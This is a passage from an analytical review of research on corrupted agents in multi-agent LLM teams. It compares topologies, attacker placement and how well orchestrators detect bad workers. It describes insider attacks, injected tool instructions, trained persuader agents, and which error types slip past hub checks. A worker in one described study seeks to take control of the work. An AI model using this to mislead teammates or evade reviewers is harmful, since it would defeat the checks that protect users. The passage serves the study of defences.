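| Complete graph | any | 5 | 1.0 | 0.408 | 80.4 |
| Cycle | any | 2 | 1.8 | 0.408 | 78.2 |
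| Binary tree | root | 2 | 1.6 | 0.512 | 75.0 |
| Star with ring | hub | 5 | 1.0 | 0.544 | 66.8 |

The attacker is in the most remote position in the chain but the most central one in the star. A ranking of these teams therefore mixes the effect of topology with that of the attacker's position.

The attacker reaches every honest agent in both the star and the complete graph, yet the complete graph ended 13.6 points higher. This is probably because each honest agent there receives messages from more honest agents. In the star with a ring, an honest agent receives messages from the hub and two neighbours, so a third of its input comes from the attacker. In the complete graph the share is a fifth. An ordinary star might have scored even lower than 66.8, because its outer agents would receive messages only from the corrupted hub.

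Adding a second attacker lowers the complete graph's Fact score from 80.4 to 58.5, but the chain's only from 84.2 to 81.4. The attackers' placement may explain this too. In the two-attacker dialogues that Yu and colleagues print, the attackers are the first two agents. If they were also the first two in the chain, the first could talk only to the second, and still only one honest agent would hear a lie directly.

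Yu and colleagues compare their statistics with the final accuracies using Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Network efficiency has a tau of −0.20 on Fact and −0.40 on CSQA, which weakly supports the claim that sparse teams are safer. The attacker's centrality has a tau of −0.90 on both, the lowest possible value here because the cycle and the complete graph tie on centrality. In every other pair of topologies, the team with the more central attacker ended less accurate. A negative tau is what one would expect if a better-placed attacker does more harm, though Yu and colleagues treat it as a failure to predict safety.

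Five teams are too few to prove that the attacker's position is the cause, and the CSQA test of positions is evidence against it. When Yu and colleagues moved the star's attacker from the hub to the rim, final accuracy rose only from 53.5 to 55.5. Accuracy also rose when they moved attackers to more central places, from 65.4 to 67.5 when the chain's attacker moved to second place and from 57.5 to 58.0 when the tree's moved from the root to its left child. An attacker on the star's rim is less central (0.375) than any agent in the cycle, yet the star still ended about six points below the cycle.

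So on CSQA the star did badly wherever the attacker was. But an attacker on the rim of this star still reaches three honest agents, including the hub. The chain suffered almost no damage on CSQA, so there was little for a new attacker position to change. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the test on Fact, where the topologies differed most.

### The advice about links and distance

The 2024 version ends with two traits of a safe topology. The second, as printed, is that a smaller average distance to the attacker makes a team safer, but the abstract states the opposite. The printed trait is almost certainly a slip, because its example is an agent whose accuracy falls by about 10 points when it sits next to the attacker in the cycle instead of at the far end of the chain. The mean distances in the table above also support the abstract, except for the complete graph. In the ACL version, Yu and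 colleagues drop the claim about distance and make small team size the second trait.

The evidence for small teams is that adding honest agents helps little and can hurt. According to the text, the star's accuracy on Fact fell from 75.0 to 74.9 and then 71.1 as the team grew, while the tree's rose from 78.2 to a peak of 83.9. These starting values do not match the main results, which list 75.0 for the tree and 78.2 for the cycle. The labels are probably off by one topology, so it is unclear which team declined.

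The first trait, fewer links, appears in both versions of the paper, but some of the paper's own results don't fit it. The complete graph has the most links possible and came second on Fact. On the same questions, a layered team of six ended at 85.2 and a nine-agent grid at 85.6, both slightly above the chain, even though a chain has the fewest links that can connect a team. A star with two centres scored 81.2, about 14 points above the star with one.

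### Why the pipelines did worse

The chains that Huang and colleagues tested and the chain in NetSafe have little in common beyond the name:

| | Huang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of links | mostly one way | both ways |
| Division of work | each agent does a different part | every agent answers the same question |
| Corrupted agent | the coder, partway along | the first agent, at one end |
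| Position of honest agents | later ones work from the coder's program | each has its own answer before hearing the lie |
| Score | the quality of the delivered work | the mean accuracy of honest agents |

The pipeline experiment tests whether agents repair damaged work, while NetSafe tests how far a false opinion spreads. A tester at the end of the pipeline receives a faulty program and has to repair it or pass it on. The last agent in the NetSafe chain already has its own answer, and at least five rounds pass before anything that began with the attacker can reach it.

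The central agents differ just as much. In the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, an honest judge or critic checked a corrupted worker. In NetSafe's star, the hub is the corrupted agent. The star's poor result therefore isn't evidence that an honest orchestrator fails to stop a corrupted worker. The star also isn't a direct test of a corrupted orchestrator, because its hub can't give orders or overrule other agents.

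The scores also measure different things. Suppose the six NetSafe agents voted, the attacker always voted for the wrong answer, and the team needed four correct votes to win. In the star, where the honest agents' mean accuracy was 66.8%, the team could win anywhere from 17% to 83% of the questions, depending on how the agents' mistakes were spread across them. In the chain, where mean accuracy was 84.2%, the range is 60% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, the star could even win more questions than the chain.

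### Did the pattern come back?

Several of the same researchers ran chains and stars again while testing a defence. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to spot corrupted agents and cut their outgoing links, and they also report results for teams without this protection. They used five models and five tests. In three, the attacker misled the others about questions from CSQA, MMLU (a set of exam questions on many subjects) or GSM8K (the source of GSMath). In the fourth, the attacker passed on malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and in the fifth, it argued from false material planted in its memory.

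Their attack success rate is the share of agents that behave wrongly or maliciously. It includes ordinary mistakes, which is why it starts well above zero in these examples:

| Test and model | Topology | Before messages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA, DeepSeek-V3 | chain | 23.8 | 39.7 | 50.3 | 55.3 |
| CSQA, DeepSeek-V3 | star | 24.7 | 48.4 | 66.3 | 74.4 |
| CSQA, GPT-4o-mini | chain | 29.1 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 45.9 |
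| CSQA, GPT-4o-mini | star | 29.1 | 39.4 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | chain | 19.6 | 26.4 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | star | 18.7 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 |

On CSQA, the star ended worse than the chain with all five models, as it had in NetSafe. With GPT-4o-mini, the model both studies used, the gap was 2.8 points, compared with 4.9 in NetSafe after the same number of exchanges. On MMLU, the chain ended worse with three of the five models. On GSM8K, the attack again did little in either topology, and the chain ended worse with four models. Across all 25 combinations of test and model, the star ended worse in 14 and the chain in 11.

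Measured instead by the rise from the starting level, which allows for ordinary mistakes, the star did worse in 15 comparisons. One MMLU comparison is doubtful in both counts because the chain's undefended results for DeepSeek-V3 in rounds 1 to 3 are practically identical to those for Llama 3.1 70B, which looks like a copying error. Even without that comparison, the star's disadvantage outside CSQA is too irregular to support a general ranking.

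The two experiments may also have used different kinds of chain. Wang and colleagues specify that an agent acts only after every agent that sends to it has finished, which is impossible if two agents are waiting for each other. Their links therefore appear to run one way within a round, unlike those in NetSafe. They report only that they gave the attacker role to "certain agents", without stating how many or in which positions, so a star with a corrupted hub and a star with a corrupted leaf would have the same label.

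## How does damage change when only the corrupted agent's position changes?

NetSafe mixed the effect of position with that of topology. To separate them, an experiment has to keep the team fixed and move the corruption from one agent to another. Two studies from November 2026 come close to doing this, and in both a corrupted hub does far more damage than a corrupted leaf. In chains, damage usually grows as the corruption moves towards the final agent. The opposite should happen when an early agent holds information that the later ones lack.

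### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose one agent in a five-agent chain introduces an error, and each later agent independently corrects it with probability 0.4. An error from the agent in position $i$ has to get past $5 - i$ later agents, so it survives with probability

$$0.6^{\,5-i}$$

For positions 1 to 5, this gives 0.13, 0.22, 0.36, 0.60 and 1. The last agent's errors always survive because no other agent reads its work before delivery.

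Suppose the team is a star with four workers, and the hub catches 80% of their errors before it delivers the answer. A corrupted worker then makes the final answer wrong 20% of the time, while a corrupted hub always does.

In a five-way vote, the bad agent always votes for the wrong answer and sways each of its four peers independently with probability $p$. The wrong answer needs three votes, so the attack works if the bad agent sways at least two peers:

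$$1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3$$

The vote fails 18% of the time if $p$ is 0.2 and 69% if $p$ is 0.5. The corrupted agent's position makes no difference because all five agents are in the same situation.

| Arrangement | Average over all five positions | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 46% | 100% |
| Star | 36% | 100% |
| Vote, $p = 0.2$ | 18% | 18% |
| Vote, $p = 0.5$ | 69% | 69% |

Average damage is the right measure for an accidental fault that is equally likely to strike any agent, but worst-case damage matters more when an adversary can choose which agent to corrupt. The safest team can differ between the two measures. With persuadable voters ($p = 0.5$), the vote has the highest average damage in the table but a lower worst case than the chain or the star.

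If an experimenter never corrupts the agent that delivers the answer, the chain's average damage falls to 33% and its worst case to 60%, while the star's average and worst case both fall to 20%.

### A planted answer in five topologies

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner and colleagues ran an experiment much like this calculation. They planted the fixed sexist answers described earlier and used three yes-or-no tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether a diabetes patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Each task has 1,000 cases, split evenly between men and women and between true answers of yes and no.

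Every team has five agents, all running on the same model and reading the same profile of the person. The topologies are a star, a chain, a cycle, a mesh and a complete graph. In the cycle, the fifth agent's answer goes back to the first agent, which makes the final decision. The five models tested are open-weight and come from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. One of them, Qwen3-8B, also ran in a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

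Chataigner and colleagues corrupted one agent at a time in the chain and the cycle. In the star, they corrupted either the hub's opening answer or the answers of one to four leaves. In the mesh and the complete graph, they corrupted one to four agents in either the first or the second of three rounds.

The experiment never corrupts the final decision. The last agent in the chain is always honest, the hub decides honestly even if its opening answer was false, and all five votes in the mesh and the complete graph are honest. The experiment measures how well a team recovers from an earlier false statement, and leaves out the positions where damage is 100% in the toy model.

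Their basic measure, decision divergence, is the share of changed decisions defined earlier, now counted for single agents and written $D_{a,t}$ for agent $a$ in round $t$. Chataigner and colleagues call it "induced" for agents that only heard the planted answer, and "continued" for an agent that carried the planted answer and later answers again for itself. To compare whole teams, they average it over $\mathcal{A}$, the agents that answer after the corruption and could have been affected by it, and over the rounds $\mathcal{T}_a$ in which each of them does so:

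$$\text{total divergence} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_a|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_a} D_{a,t}$$

Noise between uncorrupted runs is negligible for Qwen3-8B without thinking and both Gemma models, but substantial for Qwen3-8B with thinking and the two Qwen3.5 models, where it reaches 0.39 on the diabetes task. The evidence about position therefore comes mainly from the first three set-ups.

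### The star and the chain

With Qwen3-8B, one false answer from the hub did more damage than false answers from all four leaves together. A false opening answer from the hub changed about 27% of the leaves' decisions and 22% of the hub's own final decisions. False answers from all four leaves changed about 13.5% of the hub's final decisions, and false answers from one, two or three leaves changed almost none.

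A lying leaf must overcome the hub's earlier honest answer, and usually an honest leaf as well. When the hub opens with the lie, it has no honest answer of its own to return to, and the leaves reply only after hearing the lie. The 22% therefore reflects both the hub's memory of its false answer and the influence of leaves it has already misled.

For every model, corrupting the hub caused more total divergence than corrupting any number of leaves. In the noisier models, though, even a few corrupted leaves changed the hub's decisions, and the change grew with each additional one.

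In the chain, total divergence for the larger Gemma model, Gemma-4-26B, rose from 0.17 when the first agent was corrupted to 0.30 when the fourth was. The 0.17 is an average over the four agents after the first, while the 0.30 covers only the last agent. Since divergence generally shrinks from one agent to the next, corrupting the first agent probably changed the final decision in fewer than 17% of cases. The published averages therefore probably understate how much an early position limits the damage.

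The rise also depends on the task. Divergence for Gemma-4-26B rose from 0.19 to 0.40 on reoffending and from 0.22 to 0.38 on hospital returns. Given the overall averages, it must have risen only from about 0.10 to 0.12 on income.

Gemma-4-26B shows the clearest rise in damage in the experiment, but its decisions in the chain moved away from the planted answer more often than towards it. The lie changed its decisions without persuading it. Qwen3-8B followed the lie, but its pattern is less regular. Corrupting the first agent changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, while corrupting the second changed 32% of the third's. Both receiving agents were one step away from the lie, so distance alone does not explain the damage.

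Chataigner and colleagues also planted random answers unrelated to gender in Qwen3-8B teams. These often changed more decisions than the sexist answers did, but in no consistent direction. Much of the divergence may therefore come from receiving any badly founded answer, so the divergence is a poor estimate of how often an attacker would get a particular outcome.

Two other experiments support the general pattern in chains. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) showed slanted social media comments to one agent and measured how far its judgment and those of later agents shifted. When the later agents did not see the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs. If it shrank by the same proportion at each handoff, each one removed about 32%, a little less than the 40% in the toy model. The shift shrank less when every agent saw the comments.

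*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found a similar pattern within a single model's reasoning on school maths problems. A wrong number inserted at the last of four steps lowered accuracy by 51.7%, compared with 14.6% at the second step. In both settings, a late error leaves fewer chances for correction, although a model rereading its own work differs from a new agent checking it.

### The cycle and the voting teams

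The cycle is an exception to the pattern, because corrupting its fifth agent does less harm than corrupting its fourth, even though the fifth speaks immediately before the final decision. With Qwen3-8B, corrupting the fifth agent changed about 14% of final decisions, while corrupting the fourth changed 28%. The same drop appears in every model except Qwen3.5-9B, whose results stay within its noise.

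Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent recognizes the crude sexism when it comes directly from a corrupted fifth agent. When the fourth agent is corrupted instead, the fifth rephrases the bias, which may make it harder to spot. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the last agent in the chain also hears the crude version directly from the fourth and is often swayed. The cycle's first agent may resist because it has already given an honest answer and can compare the lie with it.

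Chataigner and colleagues read 57 income cases in which the first agent switched from a right answer to the planted one after hearing from the corrupted fifth agent. The first agent often rejected the corrupted agent's argument about gender but still changed its decision. For women, it dismissed evidence such as education or capital gains that it had previously found sufficient. An auditor who searched the messages for openly sexist reasoning would have missed these cases.

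Returning to an earlier answer seems to limit the damage. Chataigner and colleagues found that the first agent's final decision in the cycle changed less than the last agent's decision in the chain, wherever they placed the corruption.

The mesh and the complete graph changed least. Total divergence stayed low with one to three corrupted agents. With four, it reached only 0.10 in the mesh and 0.12 in the complete graph for Qwen3-8B. Voting then kept some of the changes in individual decisions from affecting the team's decisions. In one mesh test with four corrupted agents, individual decisions diverged by 0.10 but the team's decisions by only 0.05.

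Timing mattered more here than position. The corrupted agents returned to their normal answers more readily if they had answered honestly before giving the planted answer, particularly in the complete graph. Even when four of the five agents were corrupted, all four went back to answering for themselves before the vote, which the bad agent in the toy model never does. These results therefore make voting look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker.

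### A persuasive insider on six graphs

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested an insider attacker that keeps arguing. They first trained a small model to imitate honest agents, using records of their conversations. The attacker then trained against this model and earned a reward when the imitated agents failed at their task.

In one task, a game, each agent starts on a random whole number from 0 to 20, and the honest agents try to settle on the same number. In each round, an agent sees its neighbours' numbers and latest messages, sends a message and chooses its next number. In a complete graph of three honest agents and the corrupted agent, the honest agents reached agreement within ten rounds in 14.0% of games, compared with 45.8% without an attack.

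Ju and colleagues then moved the insider, without retraining it, to graphs with five honest agents and allowed 20 rounds. In the comparison without an attack, a neutral honest agent takes the insider's place, and the score still measures only whether the other five agree. The path in these tests is a line with two-way links.

| Insider's place | Honest agents it reaches directly | Agreement without insider | Agreement with insider | Share of agreement lost |
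|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 5 | 24.1% | 1.8% | 93% |
| Complete graph | 5 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| Middle of a path | 2 | 12.9% | 2.5% | 81% |
| Ring | 2 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 84% |
| End of a path | 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% | none |
| Leaf of a star | 1 | 80.4% | 88.1% | none |

Ju and colleagues conclude that the insider needs direct contact with the agents it is trying to influence. The drops fit this conclusion well: 22 points at the hub and 21 on the complete graph, about 10 in the middle of the path and 9 on the ring, and none at the two positions with only one neighbour.

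Low starting levels make some of these comparisons unreliable. On the ring, the honest agents agreed in only 10.9% of games without an attack, so the insider could not have lowered agreement by more than 10.9 points, and it removed most of that. Agreement fell by a larger share of its starting level on the ring and in the middle of the path than on the complete graph. At the end of the path, agreement started at 2.6%, which left almost no room for a drop, so the result there cannot show that the position is harmless.

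The leaf result is more informative because agreement without an attack was 80.4% in that version of the star, compared with 24.1% in the hub version. But this gap also means that moving the insider changed more than its position. When the insider or its neutral replacement was on a leaf, the hub was an honest agent instructed to be stubborn, and the others probably settled on its number. When the insider or its replacement was at the hub, all five honest agents were on leaves.

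A leaf insider therefore had to work through a hub that was hard to persuade, which Ju and colleagues give as the reason it failed. A more suggestible hub might have passed on the insider's influence. An insider at the hub also controlled the only route between the honest agents. A hub that sent nothing might have prevented agreement almost as well, so the 1.8% reflects control of the channels as well as persuasion. The same applies to an insider in the middle of the path.

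The complete graph gives the insider no special position, but the insider still lowered agreement there. The drop varied widely across the four sets of 200 games (a standard deviation of 17.5 points), so the small difference from the drop with the insider at the hub means little. In further tests with four to eight honest agents, the insider lowered agreement by 24 to 33 points after 20 rounds.

In their other task, three honest agents and an insider debate exam questions on a complete graph. The honest agents' accuracy was 68.9% without an attack, 61.0% when an untrained model played the insider and 25.4% with the full trained attack. The insider's position stayed the same and only its skill at persuasion changed, much like raising $p$ in the toy vote. These results suggest that the planted answers in *Corrupting Ties* did little damage in complete graphs partly because the lie was crude.

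### More evidence from hubs

Abedini and colleagues also varied the attacker's position in a star of six agents. Averaged over six model families, the attack success rate was 24% with the attacker on a leaf and 65% with the attacker at the hub. On a complete graph, it was 33%.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report an even larger gap on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The agents' final accuracy was 94% with corrupted leaves and 34% with a corrupted hub. On maths questions, it was 87% with corrupted leaves and 74% with a corrupted hub.

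Six of the seven agents are bad in both cases, so the test actually moves the one good agent between the hub and a leaf. The "malicious" agents are GPT-3.5, a weaker model answering normally, and the good agent is GPT-4o-mini. With ten questions and seven agents, each score rests on only 70 answers. Zheng and colleagues show that a good hub can improve the answers of many weak leaves, while a good leaf has trouble doing so through a weak hub.

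*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests position with 10,000 simulated agents. Linked agents interact in pairs and try to choose the same word from two options, using response probabilities taken from four language models. Once the whole population has settled on one word, the experimenters replace some agents with ones that always use the other, and look for the smallest share of replacements that overturns the convention in at least half the runs.

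In every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested, an attacker needed to replace the fewest agents when targeting the best connected and the most when targeting the least connected. Only the placement of the replacements changed within each network. On a network where a few agents have very many links, the median share of agents that had to be replaced was 3% for the best connected (about 300 agents), 16% for randomly chosen agents and 35% for the least connected (about 3,500). The best-connected agents, or hubs, had over 12 times as many links as the least connected, so they took part in far more exchanges. A hub in a small team where each agent speaks once per round would not have that advantage.

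### When an early error does more harm

The toy chain assumes that every later agent can correct the error. That assumption is reasonable in *Corrupting Ties* because all five agents read the same profile and could have made the decision alone. But many chains used in practice divide the task, and a later agent may see only what the previous one passed on.

Suppose only the analyst in the chain that writes the account-balance program has read the original task, and the analyst's specification asks for a warning when the balance falls below one instead of below zero. The coder follows the specification and the tester checks the program against it, so neither has the information needed to correct the mistake. If the coder makes the same mistake while working from a correct specification, the tester can find it by comparing the program with the specification.

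In the toy model, if only the first agent could have checked a false fact, the chance of correcting it falls from 0.4 to 0. That error always survives, while an ordinary error by the fourth agent survives 60% of the time, so the early position becomes the more dangerous one.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested this mechanism on 120 maths problems. Their four agents extract the numbers, set up the calculation, compute the result and format the answer. Each sees only the previous agent's output. The experimenters always planted a bogus step with a wrong answer in the first agent's output, and varied how many later agents could see the original problem.

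On three of the four models, the chains kept 23% to 37% of their intact accuracy when no later agent could correct the fault, and 69% to 71% when all three later agents could. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved only 20% of the problems in an intact chain, too few to measure the fault's effect.

Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the agent immediately after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, that alone raised the share of accuracy kept from 37% to 76%. When Bu and colleagues replaced the problem's words with blanks, keeping the prompt about the same length, most of the benefit disappeared. Passing on all the earlier agents' outputs did not help, because those outputs contained the fault but not the original problem.

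Bu and colleagues never moved the fault to a later agent, so their results show why early errors can survive but not that early errors do more harm than late ones. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this with a small side test in MetaGPT, where corrupting the product manager did slightly more harm than corrupting the coder, who works later. The toy chain showed the opposite pattern.

A second route to the information could restore the advantage of an early position. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, message faults caused about 97% of otherwise successful runs to fail in the sequential workflow, but 37% to 62% when the worker also had a direct link to the decision-maker.

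The same problem occurs in ordinary failures, without any attacker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ten runs in which a manager gave its group a garbled task or a different one, so the agents that had to answer never received the real question. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traces the vast majority of unrecoverable failures in its pipelines to a flawed plan by the first agent. Planning may be the hardest job in those teams, so this count cannot show that the same mistake would have done less harm later. Still, a developer who guards only the last step would leave the most common source of unrecoverable failure unchecked.

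## When does an orchestrator stop a corrupted worker?

In the star that Chataigner and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B, up to three lying leaves changed almost none of the hub's decisions. Orchestrators in practical systems often do worse. To stop a corrupted worker, an orchestrator needs a second answer or other independent evidence, and it has to notice that this conflicts with the worker's answer. It must then reject that answer, even if the worker sounds very confident, and undo anything the team has already done on the worker's advice. The judge in MAD had an easier job because an honest debater always supplied a rival answer and the team did not act until the judge had decided.

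### What the orchestrator needs

Suppose the coder in the account-balance team writes a program that warns when the balance falls below one instead of below zero. An orchestrator that receives only the program has to find the error by reading the code. If a tester takes the test cases from the coder's program, they will all pass, so the tester's report won't help the orchestrator find the error.

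Even when a test fails, the orchestrator still has to recognize that the program is at fault, and the coder may insist that the test is wrong. If the program has already sent false warnings to customers, rejecting it will not retract the warnings.

The chances of getting through these steps multiply. Let $s$ be the probability that independent evidence reaches the orchestrator, $c$ the probability that it then notices the conflict, $r$ the probability that it then rules against the corrupted worker, and $t$ the probability that it does so before any lasting damage. The share of bad answers it stops is

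$$d = s \times c \times r \times t$$

If each probability is 0.9, the orchestrator stops 66% of bad answers. If $r$ alone falls to 0.3, it stops only 22%.

### Ordinary errors with and without an orchestrator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much an orchestrator helps with ordinary mistakes. They did not corrupt any agents, so their results show how well a team handles accidental errors, not errors designed to get past a check.

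The study tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks: searching the web, answering financial analysts' questions, crafting items in Minecraft, doing office tasks, fixing bugs in real software and using a command line. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. One older model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. Every architecture had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, so each member of a team could do less reasoning than an agent working alone.

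| Architecture | How it works | Tasks solved | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | one agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | three agents work alone, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | three agents debate for three rounds | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
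| Hybrid | an orchestrator directs workers who can also exchange some messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, and orchestrated teams failed about as often as one. These comparisons, shown in the last column, are calculated here from the share of tasks solved. The difference between the two kinds of team is much smaller than the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest, since those would mean that an orchestrator removes about three-quarters of the errors that independent agents let through.

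### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The two columns differ because Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. At the level of tasks, it is a ratio of failure rates:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks a single agent fails}}$$

This ratio ranges from about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not have come near 17, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks and a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only $1/0.534 = 1.87$.

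The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the text that agents produce while working. They describe the trace-level measure as the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. This description fits the independent teams badly, because those agents exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. The independent teams also took only 11.4 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent and 27.7 for an orchestrated team, so it is hard to see how they could have done 17 times the work.

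The trace-level factors are safest to use as a rough ranking of the architectures. Kim and colleagues assign each architecture a single value for all six benchmarks. In their statistical model of performance, the factor on its own has no significant effect once they control for other features of coordination ($p = 0.66$).

Their counts of factual errors are easier to interpret. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, on the financial questions, where answers are structured numbers that another agent can check. Kim and colleagues attribute the reduction to cross-checking by the orchestrator, which compares the workers' reasoning before combining their outputs. But the 22.7% also includes decentralized teams, whose members check one another in debate, so an orchestrator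 is not the only way to get this benefit.

The orchestrator reduced omissions and contradictions more than numerical errors. Omissions, in which an agent leaves out something the team has already established, fell from 24.1% in independent teams to 8.3% under an orchestrator. Logical contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, and numerical errors that build up over several steps fell from 23.2% to 18.3%. This makes sense if the orchestrator mostly reads and compares reports. It can detect that two reports disagree or that one leaves something out, but it would have to redo a calculation to find a mistake in it.

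Checking also uses part of the budget. On the command-line tasks, orchestrated teams solved 27.8% of tasks and independent teams 35.0%, although each combination had only 20 tasks. In Minecraft, the orchestrator raised the score from 17.0% to 28.2%, but a single agent scored 56.8%. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on the web-search tasks, orchestrated teams still beat independent ones: 48% to 35% with GPT-5.2, 44% to 40% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 48% to 36% with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

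Kim and colleagues gave a strong orchestrator weak workers, which is the closest they came to testing bad ones. On the web-search tasks, a GPT-5 orchestrator with three GPT-5-nano workers scored 19%, 15 points below an all-GPT-5 team. All three workers were weak, so the orchestrator may have had no good answer to choose. But a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored only 21%, so part of the loss may come from mixing models.

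### Can one detection rate explain the results?

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proposes a simple formula for the value of a hub. Suppose $n$ workers each do a separate part of a task, and each makes an error with probability $p$, independently of the others. The final result fails if any error gets through. Without a check, the probability of failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

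If a hub catches each error with probability $d$, only a fraction $1-d$ of errors gets through, and the probability of failure becomes

$$1 - \big(1 - p(1-d)\big)^n$$

Banu divides each result by $p$, the failure rate of a single agent, to get the amplification factor. This factor is at most $n$ without a hub and at most $n(1-d)$ with one. When errors are rare, the hub multiplies the factor by about $1-d$.

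In Banu's example, three workers each have an error rate of 10%. Without a reviewer, their combined result fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71 over a single worker's rate. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers the failure rate to 14.3% and the amplification to 1.43.

If the trace-level factors fitted this formula, they would give the hub's detection rate:

$$1-d = \frac{4.4}{17.2} = 0.26, \qquad d = 0.74$$

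The measured amplification factors exceed the formula's limits. With three workers and no hub, the formula allows a factor of at most 3, but the measured factor is 17.2, almost six times that. For the orchestrated teams, with $d = 0.74$, the limit is about 0.77 and the measured factor is 4.4. Banu warns against inferring $d$ or $n$ from these figures and uses them only to support the ranking. Banu also describes both factors as ratios of error rates, a definition that Kim and colleagues' revised text applies only to the much smaller task-level factor.

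The formula with $d = 0.74$ doesn't fit the actual failure rates either. If $p$ is the single agent's failure rate of 53.4%, the formula predicts that independent teams will fail 90% of tasks and orchestrated teams 36%. They actually failed 63% and 54%, respectively.

Dividing the orchestrated teams' figure by the independent teams' figure, as above, gives a different detection rate for each measure:

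| What is counted | Independent | With an orchestrator | Implied $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 | 0.74 |
| Omissions | 24.1% | 8.3% | 0.66 |
| Logical contradictions | 16.8% | 9.1% | 0.46 |
| Numerical errors | 23.2% | 18.3% | 0.21 |
| Failed tasks | 63.0% | 53.7% | 0.15 |

The division is only approximate when errors are common, but the exact formula still gives just 0.20 for failed tasks. An orchestrator also changes how the team splits the work, so none of these values measures detection alone. The 0.74 figure is the most favorable of several possible estimates.

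The formula also leaves out two practical problems. A hub sometimes rejects correct work, which hurts the team even when no worker is corrupted. And workers that run on the same model may make the same mistake, which comparing their answers won't reveal.

If one corrupted worker is always wrong and its teammates are always right, the formula reduces to a failure rate of $1-d$, regardless of the number of workers. But an adversary can choose the kind of error. If the detection rates in the table held for deliberate errors, an attacker would succeed 79% of the time with a numerical error and 34% of the time with an omission. An average detection rate for accidental mistakes therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who knows which mistakes the hub tends to miss.

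### Accepting one result unchecked

An orchestrator cannot compare answers if it asks for only one. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, looked for this problem in 147 recorded runs in which people had already labelled the errors. In 78 of them (53.1%), by their description, the orchestrator accepted one worker's response as final without cross-checking it.

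No worker was compromised in any of these runs, so the figure shows how often the conditions for an attack were present, not how often an attack would succeed.

Even as a measure of unchecked acceptance, 53.1% is doubtful, because some of the runs used a single agent with no workers. These runs came from SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software bugs. The percentages Bappy and colleagues give for another type of failure imply that there were 31 such runs, leaving 116 from GAIA, a set of research questions. The GAIA system did have two levels, with one agent calling another that used search tools. Between 47 and 78 of the GAIA runs had the problem, or 41% to 67%, depending on how many of the 78 cases were single-agent runs.

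In the printed example, the orchestrator planned four searches, ran none of them and answered from memory. It skipped the step that would have given it outside evidence, so the example doesn't show it trusting a worker either. A corrupted search agent would have done no harm in that run, because the orchestrator never called it.

Bappy and colleagues also simulated compromised agents in a team of ten that included a reviewer, a critic and a validator. In one set of attacks, the orchestrator committed to a false result without verification in 79% to 83% of runs, depending on the model. These attacks also faked the reviewer's and critic's verdicts, so they don't show what an honest check would have caught. In another set, impostors replaced some of the workers. Later agents accepted and passed on the impostors' output in 76% to 78% of runs, but the team's accuracy fell less than under the other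 attacks. Bappy and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewing agents filtered out some of the damage.

### Keeping the bad answer after an objection

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what orchestrators do when a second opinion is available. In each of 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator has four workers. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a private goal that makes its advice dangerous. The fourth worker either overlooks a risk, actively pursues the harm or tries to gain control of the work. The orchestrator cannot change any files itself, so damage happens only if it lets a worker act.

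The tests covered eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and three harnesses (the software that launches the workers and returns their messages). Not every model ran in every harness, so there were 16 systems, with 27,826 valid runs.

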